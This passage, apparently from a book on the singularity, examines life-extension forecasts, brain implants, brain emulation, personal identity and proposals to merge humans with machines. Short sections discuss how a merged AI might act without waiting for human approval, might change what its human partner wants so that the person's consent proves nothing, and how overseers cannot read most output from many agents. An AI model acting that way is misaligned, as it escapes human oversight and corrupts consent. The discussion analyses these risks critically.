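A longer healthy life means fewer years of illness and frailty, but it need not change the age at which the oldest people die. If medicine halted aging, a person's chance of dying would stop rising with age. Rejuvenation would repair damage that has already built up, so a 70-year-old might have the body and the risks of a 40-year-old. Literal immortality would mean that a person could not die at all. Even Kurzweil said "I don't guarantee immortality" in Jefferson Public Radio's *Could AI extend your life indefinitely?*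 (2025).

People who stopped aging would still die eventually. In a rich country, a 30-year-old's chance of dying in a given year is roughly 1 in 1,000. People who kept that risk forever would live another thousand years on average, but half would be dead within about 700, mostly from accidents, violence and diseases that also kill the young. If medicine removed disease as well, people would be what the journalist Bryan Appleyard, quoted in *Should we treat aging as a disease?*, calls "medically immortal," though accidents and violence could still kill them.

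Most people want the first of these goals and are less sure about the rest. But *Tragedy and delight*, a paper on the ethics of slowing aging, points out that the goals may be hard to separate. A treatment that slowed aging would greatly reduce illness at every age and also lengthen life, perhaps by a great deal, so anyone who refused the longer life would have to give up the better health too.

### Longevity escape velocity

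Longevity escape velocity is the point at which medicine adds at least a year of remaining life expectancy for each year that passes. The New Yorker's *How to Live Forever and Get Rich Doing It* (2025) credits the phrase to the biological theorist Aubrey de Grey, who compared aging to falling off a cliff with a jet pack. A weak jet pack only delays the landing, but a strong enough one carries the person away from the ground.

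Suppose a person has 25 years left and medicine adds g years of remaining life each year. Every year uses up one year and gives back g, so the supply shrinks by 1 − g. The person therefore lives

25/(1 − g)

more years.

| Years gained per year (g) | Further years of life |
|---|---|
| 0 | 25 |
| 0.2 | 31 |
| 0.33 | 37.5 |
| 0.42 | 43 |
| 0.9 | 250 |
| 1 | no limit |

The middle rows use Kurzweil's estimates of present progress, which were four months a year in a 2024 talk and about five in 2026, according to Business Today's *Could today's 40-year-olds live forever?* (2026). Most of the benefit comes at the end of the scale. Raising progress from zero to five months a year adds 18 years of life, while raising it from 0.9 years to 1 year per year removes the limit.

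In reality g would change over time, and a few years' difference in age could then decide whether someone survives. If g rises in a straight line from 0.1 to 1 over sixty years, a person who starts with 25 years left dies after about 44 years. A person who starts with 30 still has three years left when g reaches 1, and survives if progress continues. In *Escape Velocity*, de Grey (2004) makes the same point with death rates. He calculates that if death rates fell by 10 percent a year at all ages indefinitely, the first person to reach 1,000 would probably be only five to ten years younger than the first to reach 150.

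He chose 10 percent because, at the ages when most people die, the risk of dying rises by about that much with each year of age. If medicine cuts the risk at every age by the same percentage each year, next year's 71-year-olds will have about the same risk of dying as this year's 70-year-olds.

This version also corrects the last row of the table. The simple formula treats 25 years as a fixed supply, but it is an average over people who die at different times. A 70-year-old has about a 2 percent chance of dying within a year. If that chance stayed at 2 percent forever, the average 70-year-old would live another fifty years. To live without limit, a person would need the risk to keep falling toward zero. The formula also leaves out who can get the treatments, whether the added years are healthy, and whether a cure for a person's particular disease arrives in time.

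De Grey thinks escape velocity is closer than it looks because the first treatments don't have to be very good. A 30 percent increase in healthy lifespan would give people about twenty more years in which researchers could develop the next treatment. He wants to repair the damage that builds up with age, which he sorts into seven kinds, rather than merely slow its accumulation. Repair would help people who are already old, and it could be repeated. The argument requires each new treatment to work on whatever kills people after the previous one. De Grey says no further conceptual breakthroughs would be necessary, but nobody can know what kills people at 150 until some live that long.

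His dates were more cautious than Kurzweil's. He wrote in 2004 that effective human therapies were probably at least 25 years away and might take 100. But he expected that within ten years, given perhaps $100 million a year, a treatment begun two-thirds of the way through a mouse's life would triple the time it had left. No such treatment appeared in those ten years, although his forecast was conditional on the funding.

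### What AI would have to add

Reaching escape velocity soon would require much faster medical progress, which people who expect it usually think will come from AI. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, made a detailed case for this speedup in a 2024 essay that is also called *Machines of Loving Grace*.

Amodei imagines millions of copies of an AI system more capable than Nobel Prize winners in most fields, all able to direct experiments. He estimates that more than half of the progress in biology comes from about one major discovery a year, usually a new technique. The same few researchers often make several of these discoveries, and some come much later than they could have. Biologists knew about CRISPR, a system found in bacteria, for some 25 years before anyone used it to edit genes. He thinks this suggests a shortage of talent, which AI could relieve. He guesses that such discoveries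 could come at least ten times as fast, giving 50 to 100 years of progress in five to ten years. He is very skeptical that 100 years of progress could happen in one year, because cells and animals grow at their own speed and some experiments have to wait for the results of others.

One result he expects is a doubling of the human lifespan to 150. Life expectancy rose from about 40 to 75 in the twentieth century, so he calls another doubling "on trend." The comparison is weaker than it looks, since life expectancy was low in 1900 mainly because so many children died. Preventing those deaths can raise the average by decades even if adults live no longer than before. *Self‐Giving and Reflections on Life Extension* discusses Jeanne Calment, who lived to 122, the oldest verified age on record. An average lifespan of 150 would exceed that by 28 years.

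Amodei acknowledges that extending life further would require different methods. He also cites drugs that increase the maximum lifespan of rats by 25 to 50 percent, which is better evidence than the trend. But if those drugs work by imitating a restricted diet, people may gain much less. De Grey argued that such a diet gives long-lived species roughly the same number of extra years as short-lived ones, and the year a rat gains would be only a small increase in a human lifespan.

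Amodei thinks that once the human lifespan reaches 150, most people now alive might reach escape velocity, though he adds that there is "no guarantee this is biologically possible." His timetable starts when powerful AI arrives. If that happens in 2028 or 2029, when Hassabis expects AGI, lifespans would double between 2033 and 2039. Kurzweil's date of 2032 is earlier than even this optimistic range.

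### The record so far

Demographers can check Kurzweil's figure of four or five months a year because it is a claim about the present. Around 2000 some expected life expectancy at birth to keep rising by about 0.3 years per year, close to Kurzweil's four months. In 2024 Jay Olshansky and colleagues tested this expectation in *Nature Aging* with data from the United States, Hong Kong and the eight countries where people live longest. *Have We Maxed Out on Life Expectancy Gains?*, an article on the longevity website lifespan.io, reports that the gains had slowed markedly since 1990. At current death rates, about 5 percent of women and 2 percent of men born recently in these places would reach 100. Even in Hong Kong, the best case, the figures were 12.8 and 4.4 percent.

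Gains in life expectancy at birth also overstate the gains for someone who is already old. In American life tables, a 65-year-old could expect about 17 more years in 1990 and between 19 and 20 in 2019, which makes g about 0.08. For Japanese women, among the longest-lived people in the world, g was about twice as high, at 0.16. These rates would add between two and five years for someone with 25 years left. Kurzweil may be counting treatments that have yet to affect death rates, but his starting point is at least twice as high as the evidence so far supports.

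Olshansky and colleagues also calculated that medicine would have to cut deaths from all causes by 9.5 percent to raise men's life expectancy from 82 to 83, and by 20.3 percent to raise women's from 88 to 89. The figure for men is nearly the same as de Grey's 10 percent, so the two sides agree on the arithmetic, at least for men. But de Grey needs a 10 percent cut every year. By Amodei's figures, death rates from cancer, where progress has been steady, have fallen by about 2 percent a year.

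The optimists reply that this evidence doesn't cover treatments for aging, because nobody has received any. De Grey accepts the data but objects to the paper's title, which calls radical life extension "implausible" in this century. He thinks the evidence shows only that it will not happen without fundamental breakthroughs. The biologist William Mair argues similarly in Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Life expectancy may be reaching upper limits—for now* (2024) that doctors spent those decades preventing early deaths, and that past data cannot show whether a therapy aimed at aging itself would work. Olshansky and colleagues agree that the limits they found "are not brick walls." In 2000 Olshansky bet the biologist Steven Austad that nobody then alive would live to 150. Austad says the paper changes nothing, since both men always assumed that he would need a breakthrough to win.

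This reply is sound, but it gives up the trend as evidence for the forecast, which must then rest entirely on therapies that do not yet exist.

### Testing a cure for aging

Animal results give some reason for hope, and the 2025 essay *Why We Can Thrive past Seventy‐Five* lists the main ones. Silencing a single gene can nearly double a worm's lifespan. Clearing out senescent cells, which have stopped working and inflame their neighbors, has also extended animals' lives. So has partial reprogramming, which makes adult cells behave more like young ones. Reprogramming is hard to control, because cells that go back too far lose their function and may become cancerous. *Self-Giving and Reflections on Life Extension*, co-written by a cancer biologist, expresses doubt that any of the leading proposals will let people live as long as they like. In July 2026, Ynetnews reported that most such work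 was still in cells, animals or preliminary human studies, and that much of it addressed particular diseases of old age instead of aging in general.

AI has begun to design drugs that work in people. In 2025 *Nature Medicine* published a trial of rentosertib, a drug that Insilico Medicine had developed with AI to treat a disease that scars the lungs. Over 12 weeks, patients on the highest dose gained an average of 98 milliliters of lung capacity, while those on a placebo lost 20. The trial had 71 patients and tested the drug against only one of the many diseases that come with age. Insilico took about a year and a half to find a target and choose a molecule, but human testing began in 2021 and had not reached its final stage four years later.

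A new drug often takes more than a decade to get from the laboratory to patients, which is a serious problem for a forecast of 2032. Therapies that will add a year of life for every year that passes by then should already be well into human trials. Kurzweil (2024), in *A.I. can radically lengthen your lifespan, says futurist Ray Kurzweil. Here’s how*, answers that by the end of the 2020s, biological simulators will produce some of the key data on safety and effectiveness in hours. But researchers can trust a simulator only after comparing its predictions with what happens in people, which takes thirty years for a drug meant to prevent decline over thirty years.

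Amodei argues that trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work, and detecting a small benefit takes a huge study. The COVID vaccines worked so well that regulators approved them in nine months. A rejuvenation treatment that worked well could also be approved quickly. About 5 percent of 80-year-olds die each year. If a treatment halved that rate, then in a one-year trial with 1,000 80-year-olds in each group, there would be about 25 deaths in the treated group and 50 in the other, which is a large enough difference to detect. A pill to slow aging in healthy 40-year-olds would be much harder to test, because so few of them would die during any practical trial.

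Amodei thinks the most important need for drugs of that kind is a reliable biomarker, a measurement such as a blood test that shows how fast someone is aging. The measurement must also improve only if aging itself slows, because a drug might otherwise change the result the way hair dye changes how old someone looks.

Forecasters who share Kurzweil's hopes mostly give later dates. Switzer's *Legendary futurist predicts the ‘end of ageing’* reports that de Grey now gives about even odds by the mid-to-late 2030s and that the geneticist George Church has suggested 2050.

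### Who would get there in time

Rich Americans already live much longer than poor ones. In 2014, life expectancy for the top 1 percent of earners was 87 years for men and 89 for women, about 15 and 10 years more than for the bottom 1 percent. Even the richest people, however, are nowhere near longevity escape velocity.

Kurzweil compares life extension to mobile phones, which only the wealthy could afford thirty years ago and which billions of people now own. Treatments may get cheaper as phones did, but unlike someone who could not afford a phone in 1995, a person with ten years to live cannot wait twenty for the price to fall. De Grey took this problem more seriously, warning that rationing like that of AIDS drugs would provoke violence. He hoped governments would spend early on wide access, because they would later save what they now pay to support frail retired people.

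### Would endless life be worth having?

In a 1973 essay, the British philosopher Bernard Williams argued that nobody should want to live forever. *Immortality and Boredom* (Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin, 2014) retells his example, which comes from a play by Karel Čapek. Elina Makropulos has taken an elixir of life and is now 342. Everything has become joyless to her, and in the end she refuses more of the elixir and dies.

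Williams thought this woman's problem was a general one. In his view, people keep going because they have desires that give them a reason to stay alive, such as raising a child or finishing a book. If a person's character stays fixed, those desires will eventually run out, because everything that could matter to someone like that will have happened already. If their character keeps changing, they may never get bored, but it is unclear why they should care now about a distant successor with different desires.

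Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin reply that there are several kinds of immortality and of boredom, and that for various combinations of the two, endless life need not be boring. Fischer had argued earlier that people can enjoy some pleasures, such as food and music, again and again if they leave enough time in between.

Williams's argument also has less force against escape velocity than against immortality. Makropulos could choose to die, and so could anyone whom medicine had only stopped from aging. The risk of being bored at 342 is a good reason to preserve that choice but a poor reason to die at 80. That risk would be more serious under Kurzweil's fourth bridge, in which people back up their minds on computers. He admits that destroying every copy of oneself might be nearly impossible, and that an easy way to delete the copies would let others trick or force people into using it.

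A 2024 paper, *The irrationality of human confidence that an ageless existence would be better*, argues that dedicating effort to an ageless life is not rational because nobody can tell whether it would be better or worse. That would be a strong objection if people had to make a single, permanent choice, but they could choose ten more healthy years, see how they liked them, and choose again.

In 1993, Vinge wrote that a mind of fixed capacity could not live forever, because after a few thousand years it would resemble "a repeating tape loop" more than a person. Taken literally, this is doubtful, since a memory of only a billion bits has 2^1,000,000,000 possible states, far more than anyone could pass through before the stars burned out. But a fixed memory does fill up, so such a mind would have to forget things to keep learning. Forgetting would relieve boredom by making old pleasures new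 again, but the mind would lose its memories of the early centuries of its life.

Yudkowsky (2002), in *Singularity Fun Theory*, defends endless life on the condition that minds grow. He counts solving new and complex problems as one kind of fun and asks whether such problems could run out. Someone who has worked out how to solve one Rubik's Cube gets much less fun from the next. A more intelligent mind would tire of such puzzles sooner, because it would see that many of them are the same. But humans, though bored by problems that would occupy an ape for years, have found far more interesting ones. Yudkowsky concludes that the range of enjoyable problems seems to grow exponentially with intelligence.

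Yudkowsky admits that he has no mathematical proof, and a single step from apes to humans is weak evidence for an exponential. He also recognizes that puzzles alone would not move people, so he proposes attaching human emotions to them, including those now tied to food and sex. Love is a harder case because nobody in a safe world would need to save a partner's life. He suggests that people might adjust their emotions so that giving someone a great benefit felt just as good. He later replaced the essay with a longer series. In its answer to boredom, he accepts the second half of Williams's dilemma, since the person who never gets bored is one whose mind and feelings have changed a great deal.

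Vinge had also argued that a cure for aging would not be enough for anyone who wanted to live for many thousands of years. To live indefinitely, he wrote, "the mind itself must grow," so they would have to keep enhancing their cognition as well. He asked what fellow-feeling a mind that had grown this way could have, looking back, with the one it started from. The later mind would be everything the original person was, but vastly more, and he compared the change to new life growing out of old.

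## Merging with machines and copying minds

Vinge thought an immortal mind must keep growing. A human brain can't grow indefinitely, so such a mind would eventually need other hardware. Writers on the singularity have proposed three main ways to supply it. A brain-computer interface connects a living brain to a computer by recording its signals, stimulating it, or both. Gradual replacement swaps brain tissue for machine parts until no tissue is left. Whole brain emulation, or uploading, runs a detailed copy of a particular brain's workings on a computer.

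People often use "merging" for brain interfaces, full replacement of the brain and emulation, although the consequences are very different. A person with an interface still has a brain and can turn the device off, but a person whose brain has been fully replaced cannot go back to it. An emulation could start running while the original person is still alive, so there would be two of them.

In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Moravec, whose estimate of the brain's computing power helped others predict when the singularity would occur, described an operation that combines replacement with emulation. A robot surgeon opens the skull of a patient who stays awake, measures the outermost few millimeters of the brain and writes a program that behaves like that layer. The patient gets a button that switches between the tissue and the program. Once pressing it makes no noticeable difference, the surgeon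 makes the switch permanent, removes the layer and starts on the next. At the end the skull is empty, the mind is running on a computer, and the surgeon connects the computer to a new body.

In his 2024 book *The Singularity Is Nearer*, Kurzweil expects microscopic robots to link the outer layers of the brain to computers in the cloud during the 2030s, so that a person's neurons can work with simulated ones. The biological part would stay about the same size while the part in the cloud kept growing, until almost all of the thinking happened there. This would come close to replacing the brain, even though no tissue had been removed.

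### Implants in 2026

Of the three, only interfaces exist. In January 2024 Noland Arbaugh, paralyzed from the neck down since an accident in 2016, became the first person to receive an implant from Neuralink, Elon Musk's brain-interface company. In *The Merge*, Vance describes how a robot sewed fine threads with electrodes into the part of Arbaugh's brain that controls movement, to let him move a cursor by thinking about it. Neuralink has now worked with more than 30 participants. On November 25, 2026, it announced that US regulators had approved a pivotal trial, the kind that can support an application to sell a device. People with ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling movement, may be eligible. In *Elon Musk's Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*, Silverman writes that the implant remains experimental and that the company has not announced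 the trial's size or length.

The best evidence of what an implant can do in daily life comes from one man with ALS. Constantin (2026) identifies him as Casey Harrell in *UC Davis brain implant lets ALS patient speak with 99% accuracy*. When he tries to speak, his implant turns his brain activity into text. According to *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface*, he used it at home for more than 3,800 hours over nearly two years, with no researchers present, and kept a full-time job. He produced almost two million words at an average of 56 a minute, and rated 92 percent of the sentences as at least mostly correct. In formal tests where he tried to say words shown on a screen, accuracy was above 99 percent.

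Other groups are at an earlier stage. In September 2026 the implant maker Paradromics announced that its first participant had chosen her own words in real time and talked with her grandchildren on the phone. A review, *Current status and future prospects of brain–computer interfaces*, describes a patient with late-stage ALS who used an implant at home for about seven years without major technical failures.

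These devices restore abilities that most people already have. An implant would support the idea of a merger only if it let a healthy person do something they could not do with a keyboard or their voice.

### Would a faster connection let people keep up?

In 2018 Elon Musk described the long-term purpose of Neuralink as a connection to the brain fast enough "that we can be symbiotic with AI." He said people have "a bandwidth problem" because communicating through the fingers is too slow. On this view, the mind works faster than the body can communicate, and a faster connection would let people keep pace with machines.

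Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, quote these remarks and call the belief behind them "the Musk illusion." They measure human performance in bits per second, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit. An expert typist who writes 120 words a minute, at five characters a word, produces about 10 bits a second. Implants can be compared using the same measure.

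| Method | Speed | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|
| Implant that reads attempted handwriting (2021) | 90 characters a minute | 1.5 |
| Implant that reads attempted speech (2023) | 62 words a minute | 5.2 |
| Harrell's implant, average at home | 56 words a minute | 4.7 |
| Expert typing | 120 words a minute | 10 |
| Comfortable narration | 160 words a minute | 13 |

The table alone does not refute Musk, since fingers and mouths might be limiting everyone's speed. Zheng and Meister therefore looked for tasks that separate taking information in from acting on it. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's Cube, puts on a blindfold and solves it from memory. The cube has about 2^65 arrangements, so identifying one takes 65 bits. One record holder studied the cube for about 5.5 seconds, a rate of 12 bits a second, and took a little longer to make the moves. If the hands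 were the bottleneck, the study phase should have been far shorter. People who memorize shuffled decks of cards also do no better than about 18 bits a second, although the task hardly uses their hands. Zheng and Meister predict that Musk's brain would communicate with a computer at about 10 bits a second, which is slow enough that he could use a telephone instead.

The figure of 10 bits a second is rough. Their survey runs from about 5 for memorizing binary digits to between 30 and 50 for recognizing objects. It lists speech at 39, three times the rate for narration in the table above, because the higher estimate assumes that speech is less predictable. Matt Angle of Paradromics, in *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, puts the limit at under 50. Even at 50 bits a second, an implant would be only five times as fast as a good typist.

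Paradromics also objects that 10 bits a second may not capture the full range of human experience, since complex actions depend on continuous feedback between the senses and the muscles. The company has a financial interest in the answer because it sells high-speed implants, but its point is fair when applied to controlling a robotic arm. It supports Musk's argument less, because keeping pace with AI depends on how fast people can form ideas and make decisions.

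Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, is more cautious than Zheng and Meister. All the existing estimates come from people using ordinary bodies, so they can't rule out a faster stream of thought inside the head. Jiang doubts that a device could make much use of such a stream. An implant with more electrodes can detect a word someone is preparing, but that person may be about to reject it. They have to select and confirm the word before it counts as something they mean, which takes time. Writing skills into the brain would be difficult too. The brain activity behind a pianist's playing fits that pianist's hands and years of practice, and would need a lot of adjustment to work in anyone else.

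Suppose one person supervises a thousand AI agents, each writing only as fast as an expert typist. Together they produce 10,000 bits a second. People read English at 28 to 45 bits a second, so the supervisor can read less than half a percent of their output. An implant that doubled the supervisor's reading speed would raise that to less than one percent.

Kurzweil's version avoids this limit because most of the thinking would happen in the cloud, without passing through the person's slower brain. But that brain would then contribute perhaps 10 bits a second to a system that did nearly all the rest. Whether the person had kept up with AI would depend on whether the machinery in the cloud was part of them.

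### Scan, interpret, simulate

Nobody has begun to replace a human brain piece by piece. The closest thing in the news is a patent that Neuralink received in November 2026. Inside BCI's *Neuralink is granted a US patent on a brain interface* (2026) describes living neurons that would be grown outside the body, laid on the surface of the brain and left to grow into it. A device would read them with a camera or electrodes and send signals back with light. These neurons would add to the brain's own rather than replace them. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, so replacing them all in a year would mean replacing about 2,700 every second.

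Emulation has a more detailed plan, a three-stage roadmap that Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) drew up in *Whole Brain Emulation* after a workshop in Oxford. The first stage is to *scan* the brain, which in most methods means preserving it after death, slicing it and imaging every slice finely enough to show the connections between neurons. The second is to *interpret* the images, using software to trace each cell, find its connections and estimate how it behaves. The third is to *simulate* the result on a computer, along with a body and surroundings.

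Sandberg and Bostrom argue that to emulate a brain, it should be enough to know its parts and the rules by which each affects its neighbors, without understanding how the brain produces thought. Similarly, a programmer can write software that imitates an old computer chip and use it to play the chip's games without knowing anything about them. This depends on what they call scale separation, meaning that below some level, finer details stop mattering. If the exact position of every molecule turned out to matter, an emulation that left out molecules would fail. Most of the workshop's participants guessed that the right level lay somewhere between the firing of individual neurons and the concentrations of chemicals inside them.

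An emulation must behave like the original, and its behavior must also have the same causes. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. The model might imitate the writer's style and opinions very well. Asked about a childhood event that the diary leaves out, it would probably make something up, whereas an emulation would remember the event or say that it didn't.

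Their report is a good guide to how far each stage had come by September 2025. Scanning has advanced the most. Researchers have complete wiring maps of the worm *C. elegans*, which has about 300 neurons, and of the adult fruit fly, which has well over 100,000. They have scanned the whole brain of a young zebrafish and are still checking the map. In the mouse, the largest detailed map covers one cubic millimeter, about 0.2 percent of the brain. A human sample of about the same size is 0.00007 percent of the brain, and researchers have fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 cells.

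The cost of mapping a neuron has fallen from about $16,500 in the first worm map to about $100 in recent zebrafish work, largely because AI now does most of the tracing. At that price, mapping one human brain would still cost $8.6 trillion, and human neurons are bigger and harder to trace than a fish's. Storing the images would take more than two zettabytes, or two billion terabytes, before compression.

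Interpretation is much further behind. The first map of the worm's wiring dates from 1986, but almost forty years later, models based on such maps reproduce only some of its behavior. A wiring map shows which neurons connect, but usually not how strongly or with what chemicals. Researchers can try to learn this by recording living brains, but nobody has recorded more than 90 percent of any animal's neurons at once in enough detail to see each one fire. Zanichelli and colleagues expect this gap to last, because only a dead brain can stay under a microscope for as long as necessary. The roadmap therefore needs a reliable way to work out what neurons do from how they look, which they describe as an unsolved problem.

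Simulation is less of an obstacle. A single graphics processor can run a model of an insect's whole nervous system, and large clusters have run networks approaching the size of a human brain. But those networks used heavily simplified neurons, and their wiring was not copied from a real person's brain.

### Neuron by neuron

Even if these technical problems were solved, people would still want to know whether they would survive the procedure. In the 2010 article that restated Good's argument, Chalmers imagines a patient who has 1 percent of the brain replaced each month by circuits that do the same job. It seems obvious that the same person is still there after the first month, and no later month looks different enough to kill the patient. After 100 months the whole brain is artificial, and if the patient survived every replacement, the resulting machine is still the same person.

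The conclusion fits the *pattern view*, which Moravec defended. On this view, a person is a pattern of memories, character and thought, and the material that carries it doesn't matter. The body constantly replaces the molecules in its cells and nobody thinks this is fatal, which gives the view some support.

Supporters of the *biological view*, such as the philosopher Eric Olson, hold that a person is a living organism. On this view, a computer program that copied someone's mind would not be that organism, just as a perfect simulation of a cat would not be a cat. Gradual replacement is harder to judge, because organisms survive with artificial parts. But the brainstem coordinates the heart and lungs, and once a machine has taken over that job too, it is doubtful that the original organism is still alive.

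Someone who holds the biological view therefore has to reject a step in Chalmers's argument, but does not have to identify the month in which the person dies. A series of changes that each look harmless can still add up to a death, just as losing hairs one at a time eventually makes a person bald, though no single loss does.

The philosopher John Searle imagined a patient whose conscious experience shrinks as chips replace parts of the brain, although the body keeps behaving normally. The patient tries to tell the doctors about going blind, but hears their own voice say that everything looks fine. Moravec's button would not help, because the program would press it and report no difference. Chalmers finds such a case implausible, since the patient would be thinking clearly and yet be completely wrong about their own experience. His argument is reasonable but not a proof, and observing the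 patient from outside could not settle the question.

### A copy while the original lives

Suppose that a scanner can read a brain without harming it. It scans a woman, and an emulation of her starts up on a computer. Both remember walking into the clinic that morning. It seems natural to say that the woman who walks out is the one who walked in, and that the emulation is somebody new. If so, killing her a minute later would not turn the emulation into her.

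Kurzweil recognized in 2005 the difficulty of claiming that gradually replacing a brain preserves the person but copying it does not. Both procedures can end with exactly the same machine and no living brain. If only replacement preserves the person, the difference must lie in how the machine came about, perhaps in the unbroken activity of one brain.

Two copies of the pattern also pose a problem for the pattern view. If the woman and the emulation are each the same person as the woman who arrived, they must be the same person as each other. Yet they can hold a conversation, disagree and die at different times.

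The British philosopher Derek Parfit thought the puzzle came from asking the wrong question. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he imagined a surgeon who puts each half of someone's brain into a different body, and two people wake up with that person's memories and character. The original cannot be both of them, and there is no reason to pick one over the other. But if only one half had survived, most people would say the patient had lived, so it is strange to call the operation a death because both halves survived.

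Parfit concluded that what matters in survival is that someone in the future has one's memories, intentions and character, connected to one's present mind in the right way, whether or not that person is oneself. He thought almost any reliable cause of this connection would do. The emulation would then give the woman most of what she wanted from staying alive, even if it was not her. Sandberg and Bostrom left a similar possibility open. Their highest standard of success would accept an emulation as a "surviving continuer" of a person, if not as the same person, as long as it was rational for that person to care about its future as they do about their own.

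Parfit's argument about the divided brain is hard to answer, but also hard to believe in the case of the woman who learns that she will die tomorrow and that her copy will be fine. Parfit would say that she should be less afraid than she is, and he said the view comforted him.

Whether a person should undergo a destructive scan may depend more on their alternatives than on which view is right. Someone who is about to die anyway has little to lose, and a great deal to gain if Parfit or Moravec is right. A healthy person could lose several decades of life if both are wrong.

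### If people become the machines

People who propose merging with machines as a response to AI are also motivated by survival, but the threat they see is the machines themselves. In a 2017 blog post called "The Merge," Sam Altman argued that two species that both want to dominate the planet will come into conflict. The Debrief's *Altman's Merge Labs Joins the High-Stakes Race to Merge Human Minds* recounts that he thought everyone should want to be on "one team" and that a merge was probably the best case. Musk has more gloomily called humanity a "bootloader" for digital superintelligence. Arena Magazine explains that a bootloader is the small program that starts a computer's main software, after which its work is done.

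The argument needs at least four premises:

1. Superhuman machines will compete with humans for control if the two remain separate.
2. A merged being would have human interests as its own.
3. The technology will be ready before the machines are too powerful.
4. Enough people will join.

The first premise, that machines would compete with people, is uncertain because aligned machines might not. It is also a poor argument for merging, because humans already belong to one species and have still fought each other throughout history. Merged beings could do the same with much better weapons.

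The second is the weakest, because the human part is a bottleneck. If a merged system waits for its human part, at 10 bits a second, to approve each important decision, it will lose to a rival that does not wait. If it acts without approval, the human part is no longer in control. Similarly, in chess, human partners once improved the play of computers but now add little. Vinge's argument that competitors will prefer machines without strict rules would also apply to machines without slow human partners.

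Merging with an AI that has harmful aims wouldn't correct those aims, and it might give the AI a way to change what the person wants. The person might then agree with everything the AI did, so their agreement wouldn't be evidence that its aims were good. Merging would be safe only with an AI that people already had good reason to trust, and providing that reason is most of the alignment problem that merging was supposed to avoid.

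The timing looks bad for the third premise. Hassabis expects AGI in 2028 or 2029, and Neuralink has only just received approval for a trial meant to help people with ALS use a computer. As for the fourth, most healthy people are unlikely to want brain surgery. Those who refused or could not afford it would face both the machines and a more powerful group of merged people, who would resemble the "sinister elite" that Vinge feared.

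Truthdig's *Sam Altman's Dangerous Singularity Delusions* objects that Altman's good outcome would itself mean the extinction of the human species, which the plan is meant to prevent. Whether that would be a catastrophe depends partly on which view of identity above is correct. If people are patterns, everyone could survive the end of *Homo sapiens*. But fully replacing every brain would kill everyone if people are organisms, even though the machines left behind would sincerely report that all had gone well.

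Supporters of merger can reply that it could be worthwhile even if it doesn't guarantee safety. Hyperdimensional's *Humanity's Next Leap* argues that people will struggle to keep their grasp on the world without new technologies, including "the accelerated fusion of man and machine." Better interfaces might help people understand and supervise AI for a while, especially if AI developed slowly. That benefit is modest, and good software on an ordinary screen might provide much of it.

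Altman has since described the idea in gentler terms. In June 2025 he wrote that "the merge happens slowly," as TechRadar reported. In May 2026 he said that OpenAI wanted to build "tools to augment and elevate people," a line that The Nation (2026) contrasts with his earlier post. In January 2026 OpenAI took part in a funding round of about $250 million for Merge Labs, a brain-interface start-up he helped found. OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) gives convenience as the reason, describing interfaces as a "human-centered way for anyone to seamlessly interact with AI." That reason is much easier to defend, but a convenient interface would not protect people from a superintelligence.

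In the 2017 post, Altman began with Silicon Valley's guesses about "what year humans and machines will merge," most of which fell between 2025 and 2075. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Merge We're Not Ready For* (2026) criticizes this way of talking about the future as if it were fated. Like Kurzweil's forecasts, such talk makes the date the main question. It also turns a dispute about who should control AI into an engineering problem about how to connect to it.

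### Emulation before other AI?

Emulation is another way to build superhuman machines that are, in some sense, human. The Effective Altruism Forum post *Biological superintelligence* proposes emulations and brain implants as a safer alternative to other kinds of AI because they would closely resemble the human brain. Copies of trustworthy people could think faster than any biological researcher and might work out how to align other AI systems.

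In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom considered three possible advantages of reaching emulation first: people understand human abilities better than those of an alien kind of mind, emulations would inherit human motives, and the change might come more slowly. He had doubts about each. Human motives are not always reassuring, especially in people who suddenly gain great power, and the first emulations might have small errors that affected their character.

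Bostrom also saw two larger problems. First, research on emulation might produce *neuromorphic* AI before it produced an emulation, meaning AI that borrows some of the brain's methods without copying any particular brain. Such a system could be powerful without having human values, and he thought it might be more dangerous than AI not based on the brain at all. Second, even if emulation came first, someone would probably build other forms of superintelligence eventually, so humanity would have to get through two dangerous transitions instead of one.

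Suppose, for illustration, that going straight to AI carries a 30 percent risk of catastrophe and that the transition to emulation carries a 10 percent risk. Developing emulation first would then be safer only if it cut the risk of the later AI transition from 30 percent to below about 22 percent. Bostrom thought emulation would probably make the later transition safer, but found it very unclear whether it would do so by enough. He concluded that developing emulation first should look attractive only to someone quite pessimistic about humanity's ability to handle AI without it.

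When he wrote, one could imagine a close race between the two technologies. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation, and these researchers have yet to produce a faithful emulation of a worm. Emulation could now come first only if AI developers stopped for a very long time.

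## From hastening the singularity to preventing extinction

Some people who now want AI developers to stop used to want them to go faster. They belonged to a small circle of transhumanists who met online in the 1990s and expected technology to create minds greater than their own. Many others in that circle kept their original goal, and comparing the two groups helps explain why some changed theirs.

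### The Extropians

In 1988 Max More and Tom Bell, students at the University of Southern California, started a magazine called *Extropy*. They meant the word as an opposite of entropy, the measure of disorder in physics. More changed his surname from O'Connor to express his goal in life, "always to improve, never to be static." The Extropy Institute followed the magazine in 1992, and the debate in which Hanson and others questioned Vinge later took place on its mailing list.

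Bostrom, who took part in the list, gives More's principles in his history of transhumanism as "boundless expansion," "self-transformation," "dynamic optimism," "intelligent technology" and "spontaneous order." The last meant leaving people to organize themselves through free markets. The political theorists Duncan Bell and Apolline Taillandier report in *Cosmos-Politanism* (2024) that most Extropians who wrote about the state wanted private contracts to replace it entirely, including the police and the army. Tom Bell proposed settlements in international waters for the years before people could move into space.

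In Entman's terms, the Extropians' problem was human limits, the causes were biology and government, and the remedy was to free individuals to use technology. A world authority that could forbid dangerous research did not fit this frame. The Extropians did know that technology could be dangerous. The engineer Eric Drexler, whose work many of them admired, had founded the Foresight Institute in 1986 to prepare the world for molecular nanotechnology, in which machines would build things atom by atom. Such machines might cure most diseases but might also produce huge arsenals very quickly.

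### Hurrying to avoid extinction

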